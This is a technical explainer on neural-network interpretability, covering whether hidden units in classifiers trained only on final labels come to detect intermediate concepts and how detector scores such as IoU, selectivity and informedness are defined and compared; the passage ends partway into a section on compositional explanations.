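# Intermediate sub-task detectors in neural networks trained only on a final label

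## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A neural network usually learns from examples that each have one label. A scene classifier, which sorts photographs by the kind of place they show, learns from labels such as "bedroom" or "street". In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) examined a classifier trained on 205 scene categories with no object labels. Even so, six of the 256 units in one of its late layers responded to lamps, each to a particular type of lamp.

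The obvious interpretation, which may be correct, is that the network recognises bedrooms partly by recognising lamps. This interpretation combines several claims that need different evidence, so we need some terms to distinguish them.

### Layers, units and training on a final label

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input (for a photograph, its pixel values), the last holds the possible answers, and the layers between them are called hidden. Each layer consists of units. A unit, written here as unit $j$, takes the outputs $y_i$ of units in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ji}$, adds up the products, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function $f$:

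$$x_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, y_i, \qquad y_j = f(x_j)$$

The result $y_j$ is the unit's activity for that input. Training changes the weights and leaves the rest of the recipe alone.

Most image networks in this literature are convolutional. Each unit is a filter, a small set of weights that the network applies at every position of the picture to produce a grid of numbers called the unit's activation map. In the late layer where researchers found the lamp units, each map is 6 by 6. Researchers stretch the map to the size of the photograph and mark the places where activity is high. For a lamp unit, the marked region tends to lie on lamps. Papers also call units neurons, filters, channels or features, often interchangeably. In a network that processes speech moment by moment, a unit's activity forms a curve over time instead of a map.

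The final label is the only target that the network is trained to predict. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set out the training procedure that later networks inherited. They measured the network's error as

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \sum_j (y_{j,c} - d_{j,c})^2$$

where $c$ runs over the training examples, $j$ runs over the output units, and $d_{j,c}$ is the desired output. (Modern classifiers mostly use a different error formula, but this does not affect the argument.) A hidden unit has no $d$. Rumelhart and his co-authors described hidden units as ones whose "actual or desired states are not specified by the task".

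Hidden units change during training all the same, because the error depends on them indirectly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers $E$, in proportion to the slope $\partial E/\partial w$. A hidden unit $i$ can affect the error only through the units that it feeds, so the chain rule of calculus gives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial y_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}\, w_{ji}$$

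The calculation starts at the outputs, where there are targets, and works backwards one layer at a time.

An invented classifier sorts photographs into bedrooms and forests. One of its hidden units feeds the "bedroom" output with weight +2 and the "forest" output with weight −1. On one photograph of a bedroom, the "bedroom" total is too low, with slope −0.10, and the "forest" total is too high, with slope +0.05. The hidden unit's own slope is (−0.10 × 2) + (0.05 × −1) = −0.25, which is negative, so more activity from this unit would have reduced the error on this photograph. Gradient descent therefore strengthens the unit's connections from whichever lower units were active. Over thousands of photographs, the unit comes to respond to something that bedrooms tend to have and forests tend to lack. This could be a lamp, a pillow, a skirting board or a certain yellowish light, since nothing in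 the arithmetic favours features that have an English name.

Even so, hidden units do sometimes learn to detect recognisable features, and the 1986 paper gives an example. Its network learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, covering 24 people. The input was a person and a relationship ("Colin", "has aunt"), and the target was the person or people who fitted. Each person had a separate input unit and a separate output unit, so neither the inputs nor the targets encoded nationality or generation. After training, Rumelhart and colleagues inspected the weights of the six hidden units that received the first person's name. One unit mainly separated English from Italian people, another encoded the person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network had trained on 100 of the 104 possible facts, and it answered the other four correctly.

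### Sub-tasks and detectors

An intermediate sub-task is a simpler question, such as "Which generation does Colin belong to?", whose answer would help predict the final label but is not itself a training target. Zhou and his co-authors also examined a network trained to name objects in the ImageNet photograph collection, whose categories include many animals, and counted 15 units in one layer that responded to dogs. Those units are much less surprising than the lamp units, because training on the labels already pushed the network towards telling animals apart.

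Hsu, Harwath and Glass (2019), in *Transfer Learning from Audio-Visual Grounding to Speech Recognition*, give the usual reason for expecting sub-task detectors to appear. The objects in a scene often determine what kind of scene it is. Similarly, the meaning of a spoken sentence depends on its words, and each word depends on its phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another. A network that builds up its answer through layers can therefore detect the parts first and use them to identify the whole. This explanation is reasonable, though made after the fact, and it suggests where to look for the detectors.

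A lamp in a bedroom is one such part, and a phoneme in a word is another. *EARSHOT* (Magnuson, You and colleagues, 2020) trained a network with 512 hidden units to map recordings of 1,000 English words to word codes. Each code was a random pattern of ten ones and 290 zeros, so the codes for "cat" and "can" were no more likely to overlap than those for any other pair of words. The network never received a phoneme label, yet about half of its hidden units showed structured responses to phonemes or to features that several phonemes share, such as being nasal. Many of these units responded selectively to a family of similar sounds rather than to a single one, so the paper describes the phonological code as distributed.

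The evidence is thinner for detectors of an instrument in a piece of music. Choi, Fazekas and Sandler (2016), in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification*, trained a network to sort songs into three genres (ballad, dance and hip-hop) and then converted the patterns that drove individual units back into sound. They described one unit in the third of five layers as picking out the kick drum. They based such descriptions largely on listening to a few excerpts, and called them interpretations.

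A sub-task detector is a unit whose activity tracks the answer to an intermediate sub-task to a stated standard. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from using the word "detector" without stating a standard. Zhou's group showed people the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit, asked what the images had in common, and kept the units for which more than 75% of the images fitted the description. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) object to this method in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* and illustrate it with a lamp unit that scored 84%. That score covers only the 60 images that most strongly activated the unit. Suppose a test set has 10,000 photographs, 2,000 of which contain lamps. If 84% of the top 60 contain lamps, a threshold that admits only those 60 would catch about 50 of the lamp photographs and miss about 1,950. Lowering the threshold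 would catch more of them but usually produce more false alarms.

When Gale and colleagues counted both kinds of mistake, the most selective units they could find missed many members of their category, responded to many non-members, or both. They concluded that networks of this type do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. The two groups roughly agree about how the units behave, but disagree about how few mistakes a unit must make to count as an object detector.

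In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) published their cut-off for calling a unit a detector, so readers can at least judge how much the term means. They called a unit a lamp detector if the region where it was active and the region people had labelled "lamp" overlapped by more than 4% of their combined area. This cut-off is lenient, and they acknowledged that a different one would change the number of detectors, but they reported that the ranking of networks stayed much the same.

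Whether a unit can detect an object also depends on whether the network takes pictures as input or produces them. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied both kinds of network. In one that generates pictures of kitchens, they found a unit whose activity coincided with lampshades. The unit is active before the picture exists, so it helps to draw the lampshade and cannot be detecting it.

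### Three claims about the same unit

Someone who reports a lamp unit in a scene classifier may be making any of these claims:

1. Tracking: the unit's activity follows the answer to the sub-task, high when there is a lamp and low when there is none.
2. Dependence: the network's output depends on the unit, so that changing the unit's activity changes the output.
3. Procedure: the network works out whether there is a lamp and then uses that answer as a step towards the label.

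A researcher can check tracking by running labelled photographs through the network and recording the unit's activations. Checking dependence requires an intervention, such as setting the unit to zero. Testing the procedure claim takes more than checking tracking and dependence, because the claim concerns what the unit computes and how later layers use the result.

The bedroom-and-forest classifier shows how tracking can hold without dependence. Suppose it has a unit that is active for every photograph with a lamp and for no others, and whose weights to both outputs are zero. The unit detects lamps perfectly, but setting it to zero changes no answer because its activity never reaches the outputs. Training could easily leave such a unit in place. If the network already classifies every photograph correctly using another unit that responds to beds, the error is close to zero and gradient descent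 changes almost nothing.

Suppose the classifier has a unit that responds to quilts, and a researcher tests it on 500 bedrooms and 500 forests. Of the bedrooms, 400 have a lamp, 450 have a quilt, and 380 have both. The researcher has labels for lamps but none for quilts, and scores the unit as a lamp detector. It is active for 450 photographs, of which 380 (84%) contain a lamp, and it is active for 380 of the 400 photographs with lamps (95%). The "bedroom" output draws most of its evidence from this unit, so setting the unit to zero makes the network classify bedrooms as forests. Tracking holds, at least by that score, and so does dependence. But the network never computes whether there is a lamp, and painting the lamp out of a photograph doesn't change the unit's activity.

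The activation map would show that this unit is not a lamp detector, because its active region would lie on the bed. The map would be less useful for a unit that responded to the pool of light around a lit lamp.

If a unit tracks lamps but the network's output doesn't depend on it, correcting the unit's mistakes won't correct any of the network's. If the output depends on the unit but the unit responds to quilts, the network may pass every test of its lamp detection and still fail on a bedroom with a plain blanket.

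Trained networks can also contain information that their output does not depend on. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a separate set of activities, called a token, for each patch, plus one extra token from which it reads off the answer. In the final layers, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the network's activity) could recover the total count from a single object's token with more than 90% accuracy. But when Huang and Chang replaced that token's activity in these layers with activity from a run on an image with a different count, the network's answer did not change.

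In the middle layers they found the reverse. Probes recovered the count poorly from object tokens, but copying a token from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two. A search that began with probes would have missed tokens that affected the answer. The network was small, its images were artificial, and the count was its final label rather than a sub-task, so the experiment bears on lamp units only by analogy. It does show that how well part of a network tracks a quantity is a poor guide to whether the answer depends on that part.

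Showing that a classifier depends on an object in the picture also does not show that it depends on a particular unit. Zhou and colleagues deleted objects from photographs of bedrooms one at a time, always removing the one that mattered least to the classifier's score, until the classifier got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of the final images. The classifier's answer clearly depends on the part of the image where the bed is, but the experiment did not alter any unit, and information about the bed could reach the output by many routes.

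Intervening on a unit can show whether the network's output depends on it, but not what procedure the network uses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role, and cite an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song immediately, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream, so its effect was a misleading guide to what the region itself does. Interventions on artificial networks can mislead in a similar way, since later components sometimes partly compensate for one that a researcher has removed.

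All three claims appear in the 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues. They matched units of a scene classifier to labelled objects, which is evidence of tracking. The four units whose removal most reduced accuracy on the category "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting all four to zero lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%, which is good evidence of dependence. Bau and colleagues also interpret the detectors as breaking the classification down into "simpler sub-problems". This is the procedure claim, and the removals do not establish it, because accuracy could have fallen just as far if the snow unit responded to any broad white surface and the network had learned that such surfaces go with ski resorts.

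## Scoring a single unit as a detector

To test whether a unit tracks lamps, a researcher can set a threshold on the unit's activity and compare the result with labels. Each photograph then falls into one of four groups. A photograph with a lamp is a hit if the unit is above its threshold and a miss if it is below. A photograph without a lamp is a false alarm above the threshold and a correct rejection below it. Three ratios summarise the counts:

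$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{correct rejections}}{\text{correct rejections} + \text{false alarms}}$$

Most published scores are based on these quantities, though some use counts of pixels instead of photographs, and others compare averages without a threshold. Scores can differ sharply for the same unit. One unit in AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier from 2012 that many of these studies examine, has a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.05 at the same threshold.

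### Scoring the strongest responses

The 75% standard of Zhou and colleagues rests only on each unit's 60 strongest images, cut down to the region where the unit was active. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, marked the images that did not fit the theme they had named, and placed that theme in one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. The researchers mixed in three images to which the unit responded very negatively, and a worker could submit the task only after marking all three as misfits. The score is

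$$\text{top-activation precision} = \frac{\text{images that fit the theme}}{60}$$

A score above 75% means that at least 46 of the 60 images fit. About 60% of the units in each layer passed.

This method needs no predefined list of concepts, so it can find themes that nobody thought to label. But the same images both suggest the theme and test it, and a worker can make more of them fit by choosing a broader theme. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit is active for only the dogs and the cat. All three images that activate it show pets, so "pet" scores 1. They also all show animals, so "animal" scores 1 too, even though the unit is inactive for half of the animals.

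(Oikarinen and his co-authors call this score recall, because they use the label to predict the unit's activity rather than the activity to predict the label. Anyone comparing papers in this field has to check which way round the terms run.)

### Network Dissection

In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues replaced the workers with a labelled data set and scored each unit on all of it. The data set, Broden, merges five existing collections of labelled images and covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. The number of examples varies a great deal, from an average of 38 images for a scene to 491 for an object and 59,250 for a colour. The procedure has six steps:

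1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the network and record the activation map $A_k(x)$ of unit $k$.
2. Pool the unit's activity over all positions in all images, and choose the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of them, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
3. Stretch each map to the resolution of the labels, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation. Call the result $S_k(x)$.
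4. Mark the pixels where $S_k(x) \geq T_k$. These pixels form the unit's mask $M_k(x)$.
5. For every concept $c$, with labelled region $L_c(x)$, compute the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

6. Name the unit after its highest-scoring concept, and call it a detector if that score exceeds 0.04.

Step 5 sums over images before dividing, so each pair of unit and concept gets one score for the whole data set. Broden's source collections have different kinds of labels, so the sums include only images with at least one label of the same kind as $c$. For "lamp", these are the images with object labels.

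With pixels in place of photographs, IoU equals hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. Correct rejections do not appear, so the enormous number of lamp-free pixels cannot inflate the score. IoU is also tied to precision and recall, both counted in pixels:

$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{precision}} + \frac{1}{\text{recall}} - 1$$

At the cut-off of 0.04, the left side is 25, so the two fractions on the right must add up to 26. If precision and recall are equal, each is about 0.077. A unit can therefore qualify as a lamp detector when only about 8% of its active pixels lie on lamps and it covers about 8% of the lamp pixels.

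*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 30%. This is a fair complaint about the word "detector". But low scores are partly a product of step 2. Suppose a concept covers a fraction $f$ of the pixels, and $f$ is larger than 0.005. The best possible unit has its whole mask inside the concept. The intersection is then 0.005 of all pixels and the union is $f$, so

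$$\text{IoU} \leq \frac{0.005}{f}$$

This ceiling falls to 0.04 when $f$ is 0.125, so a concept that covers more than about 12.5% of the pixels cannot have a detector. If sky filled a fifth of the data set, a unit that was active only on sky could score no more than 0.025. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels also cannot reach 0.04, even if the mask contains all of it.

The calculation assumes that both masks are measured on the same images. The procedure actually sets the threshold using all of Broden but computes the sums for a concept over only part of it. If a unit is more active on that part, its mask covers more than 0.5% of the pixels there, which raises the ceiling.

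For a concept that covers 2% of the pixels, the maximum score is 0.25, and a randomly scattered mask would score about 0.004. To reach the cut-off of 0.04, a unit needs about 19% of its active pixels on the concept, compared with 2% by chance. The cut-off therefore selects units that are clearly more active on a concept than chance would predict, though most of their active pixels may still lie elsewhere. Each unit's name is also the best match among 1,197 candidates, so some matches will be partly due to luck. This is one reason for running the same procedure on an untrained network.

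For comparison, the best bus and aeroplane units in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, score above 0.25. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues raised the threshold share from 0.5% to 1% and took the labels from a computer model trained to outline 1,825 concepts, but left the cut-off at 0.04. Doubling the share doubles the ceiling, so a concept can cover up to about 25% of the pixels and still have a detector. Detector counts from the two versions are not directly comparable.

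Bau's group also checked the names against human judgement, using an AlexNet trained on scenes. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with its most active patches highlighted, plus a phrase, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same unit. According to the longer account, the researchers shuffled the two kinds and did not tell the raters where a phrase came from.

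The test covered only units for which people had already agreed on a valid description. In conv5, the last of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, 194 of 256 units qualified. For these units, raters accepted 71% of the names from Network Dissection and 91% of the names that people had written. The gap was smaller for object units (75% against 90%) and much larger for texture units (39% against 96%). In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the names from Network Dissection, against 82% of those from people.

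These figures support the names more than the cut-off. The raters saw only the patches that activated a unit most strongly, so the test didn't measure how many lamps the unit missed. Some errors also occur because the method can only choose names that Broden contains. For example, it named one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

A low IoU can also mean that a unit finds the object reliably but marks only a small piece of it. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, therefore count images instead of pixels:

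$$\text{detection accuracy} = \frac{\text{images in which the unit's mask touches the concept}}{\text{images that contain the concept}}$$

A unit that marks one corner of every lampshade has a low IoU but perfect detection accuracy. Detection accuracy is a form of recall, so false alarms do not lower it, and a unit that is active on some part of almost everything would also score well. It therefore makes sense as a supplement to IoU rather than a replacement.

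### Comparing average responses

Neuroscientists often describe a cell by how much more strongly it responds to one category than to others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted this idea to networks. They averaged a unit's activity over all the test images of each class (and, for a convolutional unit, over all the positions in its map) and computed

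$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average across the other classes. The hidden units in these networks never have negative activity, so this class-conditional mean selectivity runs from 0, for a unit with the same average response to every class, to 1, for a unit that is active for only one class. An index of 0.92 means the average response to the preferred class is 24 times the average response to the rest. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) computes the index separately for every class, not just the preferred one.

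The classes in this formula are the network's own output classes. Morcos and colleagues note that they did not study selectivity for features, so scoring a lamp unit this way requires replacing the class labels with concept labels. They also point out that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low index.

Comparing averages has a more basic problem, which Gale and colleagues show with invented examples. A unit that is active for one image of a class and inactive for all other images scores 1. A unit that responds strongly to all images can score 0.06, even if it responds slightly more strongly to every image of one class than to any other image.

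Real units behave similarly. One unit in fc7, the last hidden layer of AlexNet, had an index of 0.94 for one class, but only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most came from that class. Another unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. Such units stay at or near zero for most images, so their average activation for all other classes is tiny, and a modest number of strong responses is enough to give almost any class a high index.

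Speech researchers face a related choice, because a phoneme has no outline to compare with a mask. In the *Supplementary Materials* to their paper on EARSHOT, the word-recognition network, Magnuson, You and colleagues (2020) define a phoneme selectivity index. They played the network pairs of phonemes, each made of a consonant and a vowel in either order, and took the absolute value of each hidden unit's activity. For each of 39 phonemes, they averaged the response over all the pairs that began with it, during the first 60 milliseconds after its onset, when responses most often peaked. Writing $r_{ij}$ for the average response of unit $j$ to phoneme $i$, the index counts the other phonemes that $i$ beats by a margin of 0.15:

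$$\text{PSI}_{ij} = \#\{\,k \neq i : r_{ij} - r_{kj} > 0.15\,\}$$

If a unit's response to /p/ exceeds its response to /b/ by 0.24, /p/ earns one point. The maximum is 38 points. The same method works for groups of sounds, such as all voiced or all nasal phonemes.

An earlier study of electrical recordings from the surface of the human brain awarded points for statistically significant differences. Magnuson's group tried this, but even very small differences in the network reached significance. They instead chose a margin of 0.15 because it made high scores about as rare as in the human data, so the similar rarity is not evidence that the network resembles the brain.

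The index shows which sounds activate a unit most on average, but it doesn't measure misses or false alarms. A unit's average activity for two phonemes can differ by 0.15 even when many recordings of the phoneme with the lower average produce more activity than recordings of the other.

### The butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues applied these competing scores to the same units. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through an AlexNet trained on that dataset, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and examined 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers, conv5, fc6 and fc7. Layers fc6 and fc7 are fully connected, so each of their units has one value per photograph and no map. The researchers used ImageNet's labels instead of human raters, and defined a unit's precision as the largest share of its top 60 images from a single class.

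They added two measures that take account of the rest of the data set. The first is recall at perfect precision. For a class $A$ and a unit with activity $a(x)$, it is the share of the class that activates the unit more than any image from outside the class:

$$\text{recall at perfect precision} = \frac{\#\{x \in A : a(x) > \max_{y \notin A} a(y)\}}{\#A}$$

A value of 1 means that a single threshold separates the class from everything else. The measure is strict, since one unusual or mislabelled photograph among hundreds of thousands can reduce it to zero. A looser version allows 5% of detections to be wrong.

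The other measure is informedness:

$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

Informedness is 0 for a unit that is as likely to be active for non-members of a class as for members, and 1 for a perfect detector. Gale's group computed it for every class at every threshold and kept the highest value for each unit.

The results depended heavily on the measure. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a mean selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision for any unit in the network was 0.08. That unit had a precision of 0.97 for monarch butterflies, but at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarch butterfly photographs did.

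Gale and colleagues' main example is unit 1199 in fc6. Of its 60 strongest images, 59 showed monarch butterflies, which gives a precision of 0.98 and makes it a butterfly detector by the 75% standard. But the data set contained 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold that includes only those 60 images detects 5% of them. The unit's activation was exactly zero for 72 monarchs. Its mean selectivity was 0.92, and its best informedness was 0.82. They report that more than 99% of the images above the threshold that gave this informedness were not monarchs.

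An informedness of 0.82 sounds respectable, and it is compatible with almost every alarm being wrong because monarchs are so rare, at about one photograph in 581. Assume that the unit has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92, which add up to the right informedness. Then

$$\text{hits} = 0.90 \times 1{,}241 \approx 1{,}117$$

$$\text{false alarms} = 0.08 \times 720{,}295 \approx 57{,}600$$

About 98% of the alarms are wrong. With the same unit and threshold, only 8% of the alarms would be wrong on a test set with equal numbers of monarchs and other photographs.

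The assumed values give a figure slightly below the reported 99%, and no other split would reach it. Because 72 monarchs are at zero, the recall can't exceed 0.94, so with an informedness of 0.82, at most about 98.7% of the alarms can be wrong. The published number looks a little high, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the difference.

The paper uses "false alarm rate" in two senses, which can mislead readers. Its methods section defines the rate as the share of non-members that exceed the threshold, which is 8% in the worked example. In the results, the rate of more than 99% is the share of alarms that are wrong. Under the methods definition, a rate above 99% would mean a specificity below 0.01, so informedness could not be higher than 0.01.

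Gale's group also tested a popular way of interpreting units without photographs. A second network generates pictures that activate a unit as strongly as possible, and people judge whether the pictures have an object in common. Participants said yes 71% of the time for the output units, but only about 21% of the time for conv5 and fc6. In each of those two layers, at least 80% of participants saw a common object for fewer than 5% of the units. Even clear pictures predicted the other scores poorly. For example, participants saw dogs in the pictures for one conv5 unit, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest average activity was "monitor".

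### Objects that are not output classes

The butterfly example doesn't test an intermediate sub-task, because "monarch butterfly" is one of the 1,000 final labels AlexNet was trained to output. The network already has an output unit for monarchs and doesn't need a second one two layers earlier. At that layer it needs units that detect simpler features, perhaps black veins on an orange surface. A unit that detected such a feature perfectly would respond to many things besides monarchs, so it would look like a poor butterfly detector. Gale and colleagues themselves suggest that unit 1199 responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes.

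Scoring whole images is also a different test from scoring the overlap between regions (IoU). IoU depends on where in the picture a unit is active, and a single number per photograph doesn't include location. Network Dissection cannot score unit 1199 because it has no activation map.

The bus units in the same paper are a closer test. Network Dissection had identified them as bus detectors, and some were in networks trained on the 365 scene categories of the Places collection, which label the kind of place rather than the objects in it. Gale's group showed the networks 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed school buses, trolleybuses or minibuses, and calculated each unit's precision on the 100 images that activated it most.

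In VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, seven units in the last convolutional layer counted as bus detectors, with IoU scores from 0.04 to 0.15 and precision from 0.08 to 0.53. In GoogLeNet, another scene network, the precision of the 17 bus units ranged from 0 to 0.41. One of these units had an IoU of 0.08, twice the cut-off, but none of the 100 images that activated it most strongly contained a bus.

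The best of the VGG-16 units had 53 buses among its top 100 images. Random choice would have produced 0.3 on average, so this unit clearly carries information about buses. At that threshold it also misses 247 of the 300 buses, and nearly half of its alarms are wrong. (Some of those may not be mistakes: ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a bus behind a parking meter may count as something else.)

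Gale and colleagues offer one moderate standard for an "object detector", which requires that at some threshold the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. At the top-100 threshold, this unit has more hits than false alarms but not more hits than misses.

Bau and colleagues tested how well a single unit detected aeroplanes in whole images. The unit came from a VGG-16 scene classifier and had an IoU of 0.09 with aeroplanes. Several of the training scenes, such as runways and hangars, often contain aeroplanes, but the aeroplanes are never labelled. On ImageNet photographs, a threshold on the unit's peak activity separated airliners and warplanes from all other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so this corresponds to an informedness of 0.71.

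A unit with an IoU of 0.09 can therefore be quite informative about whether a photograph contains an object, even though nobody labelled that object during training. But only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes, so if the unit's recall and specificity are both 85.6%, about 99% of its detections on the full collection would be wrong. This is consistent with the balanced figure, which measures performance when photographs with and without aeroplanes are equally common.

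### Which measure suits which claim

A 99% error rate rules out using a single unit as an aeroplane alarm, but the network's later layers add up evidence from many units. With the values assumed for the butterfly unit, activity above the threshold is about 11 times as likely for a monarch as for another photograph (0.90 divided by 0.08), so one alarm raises the odds of a monarch from 1 in 580 to about 1 in 52. If three units of the same quality made independent mistakes, alarms from all three would make a monarch more likely than not. Poor precision in one unit is therefore weak evidence that the unit is useless to the network.

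A score must also be able to show that a unit has been matched to the wrong concept. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by deleting half of a concept's labels at random and, separately, by doubling the labels with random additions. A sound measure should give a lower score after either change. Top-activation precision never fell when they doubled the labels, since extra labels can only turn false alarms into hits. Recall fails the deletion test, because removing labels at random leaves the share that the unit detects roughly unchanged.

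Most failures came from rare concepts, because changing a rare concept's labels may hardly affect the score. In the butterfly example, deleting half of the monarch labels would lower informedness by less than 0.001.

Five measures passed both checks: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and ranks units exactly as IoU does. Oikarinen's group treat the checks as a minimum requirement, so a measure that passes may still be unsuitable for some purposes.

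| Claim about the unit | Suitable score | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Its strongest responses share a theme | Top-activation precision | Recall at the same threshold |
| It marks where a concept is | IoU | The concept's share of the pixels, which sets the ceiling |
| It prefers one category on average | Class-conditional mean selectivity; phoneme selectivity index | The score of the runner-up category, and how far individual responses overlap |
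| Its activity is evidence that a concept is present | Informedness | The threshold, and scores for broader and narrower concepts |
| Its alarms are reliable by themselves | Precision and recall at one threshold, or the area under the precision-recall curve | How common the concept is in the test set |
| It separates one category from everything else | Recall at perfect precision | The number of images tested, since one exception can decide the score |

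## Groups of units, directions and automatic descriptions

Most detector scores, including IoU and informedness, compare one unit with one labelled concept. They are low if the network spreads the concept over several units, and they require labels for the concept. Researchers address the first problem by searching over combinations of units or combinations of concepts, and the second by using other networks to propose a name for each unit.

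### Polysemantic units and superposition

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts, such as lamps and buses. One possible cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept then has its own pattern of activity, and the patterns have to share units. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, give a counting argument for expecting such sharing: a layer usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts a network may need to interpret a complex scene. AlexNet's conv5, for example, has 256 units for Broden's 1,197 concepts. (A classifier may not need most of them, so the argument is suggestive rather than decisive.)

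Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and every photograph contains a lamp, a dog or a bus:

| Photograph contains | A | B | A − B | B − A | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bus | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Unit A responds equally to lamps and buses, so no threshold on it separates the two. If lamps and buses are equally common, its precision as a lamp detector is 50%. But A − B exceeds 0.5 only for lamps, B − A exceeds 0.5 only for dogs, and A + B exceeds 1.5 only for buses. Each of these weighted sums is called a direction, because its weights define a direction in a space whose axes are the units. Units in the next layer also compute weighted sums, so they could pick out any of the three concepts.

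The scheme fails when a photograph contains both a lamp and a dog. If the activity is the sum of the two patterns, it is (1, 1), the same as for a bus. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

Polysemantic units do not prove superposition. A network with two units that has to represent only lamps and dogs could use the patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first unit would then be polysemantic, even though the network has enough units to give each object its own.

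### Weighted combinations of units

Fong and Vedaldi tested whether combinations describe concepts better than single units do. They started from the thresholded maps of Network Dissection and learned one weight per unit for each concept:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

The square bracket equals 1 where unit $k$ exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Pixels above 0.5 form the predicted region. They learned the weights on one set of images and calculated IoU on another, for 682 concepts with outlined regions. For comparison, they chose the best single unit for each concept in the same way.

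In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's object labels, a weighted combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 76% of concepts in conv5 and 92% in the first layer. The exceptions were mostly concepts with very few examples, where the weights overfitted, or objects that covered less than 1% of the image.

This version of IoU uses only images that contain the concept, so false alarms in other images do not lower the score. Fong and Vedaldi avoided this problem in a second test, which used the average activity of each unit to predict whether a concept appeared anywhere in an image. They measured accuracy on equal numbers of images with and without the concept. In conv5, combinations of units matched or beat the best single unit for 88% of concepts.

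They then kept only the units with the largest weights and relearned the weights. Outlining worked best with about 8 of conv5's 256 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. So an object concept in this network seems to involve several units but only a small part of the layer.

Single units also responded to several concepts. One conv5 unit responded to the torsos of sheep, cows and horses. That unit may detect a single concept, "animal torso", for which Broden has no label. Counting how many concepts share a best unit is less informative, because with 682 concepts and only 256 units, some must share.

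### Logical combinations of concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, still described individual units but used more complex descriptions. Their method combines labelled concepts using AND, OR and NOT, and searches for the formula whose region best overlaps the unit's mask.

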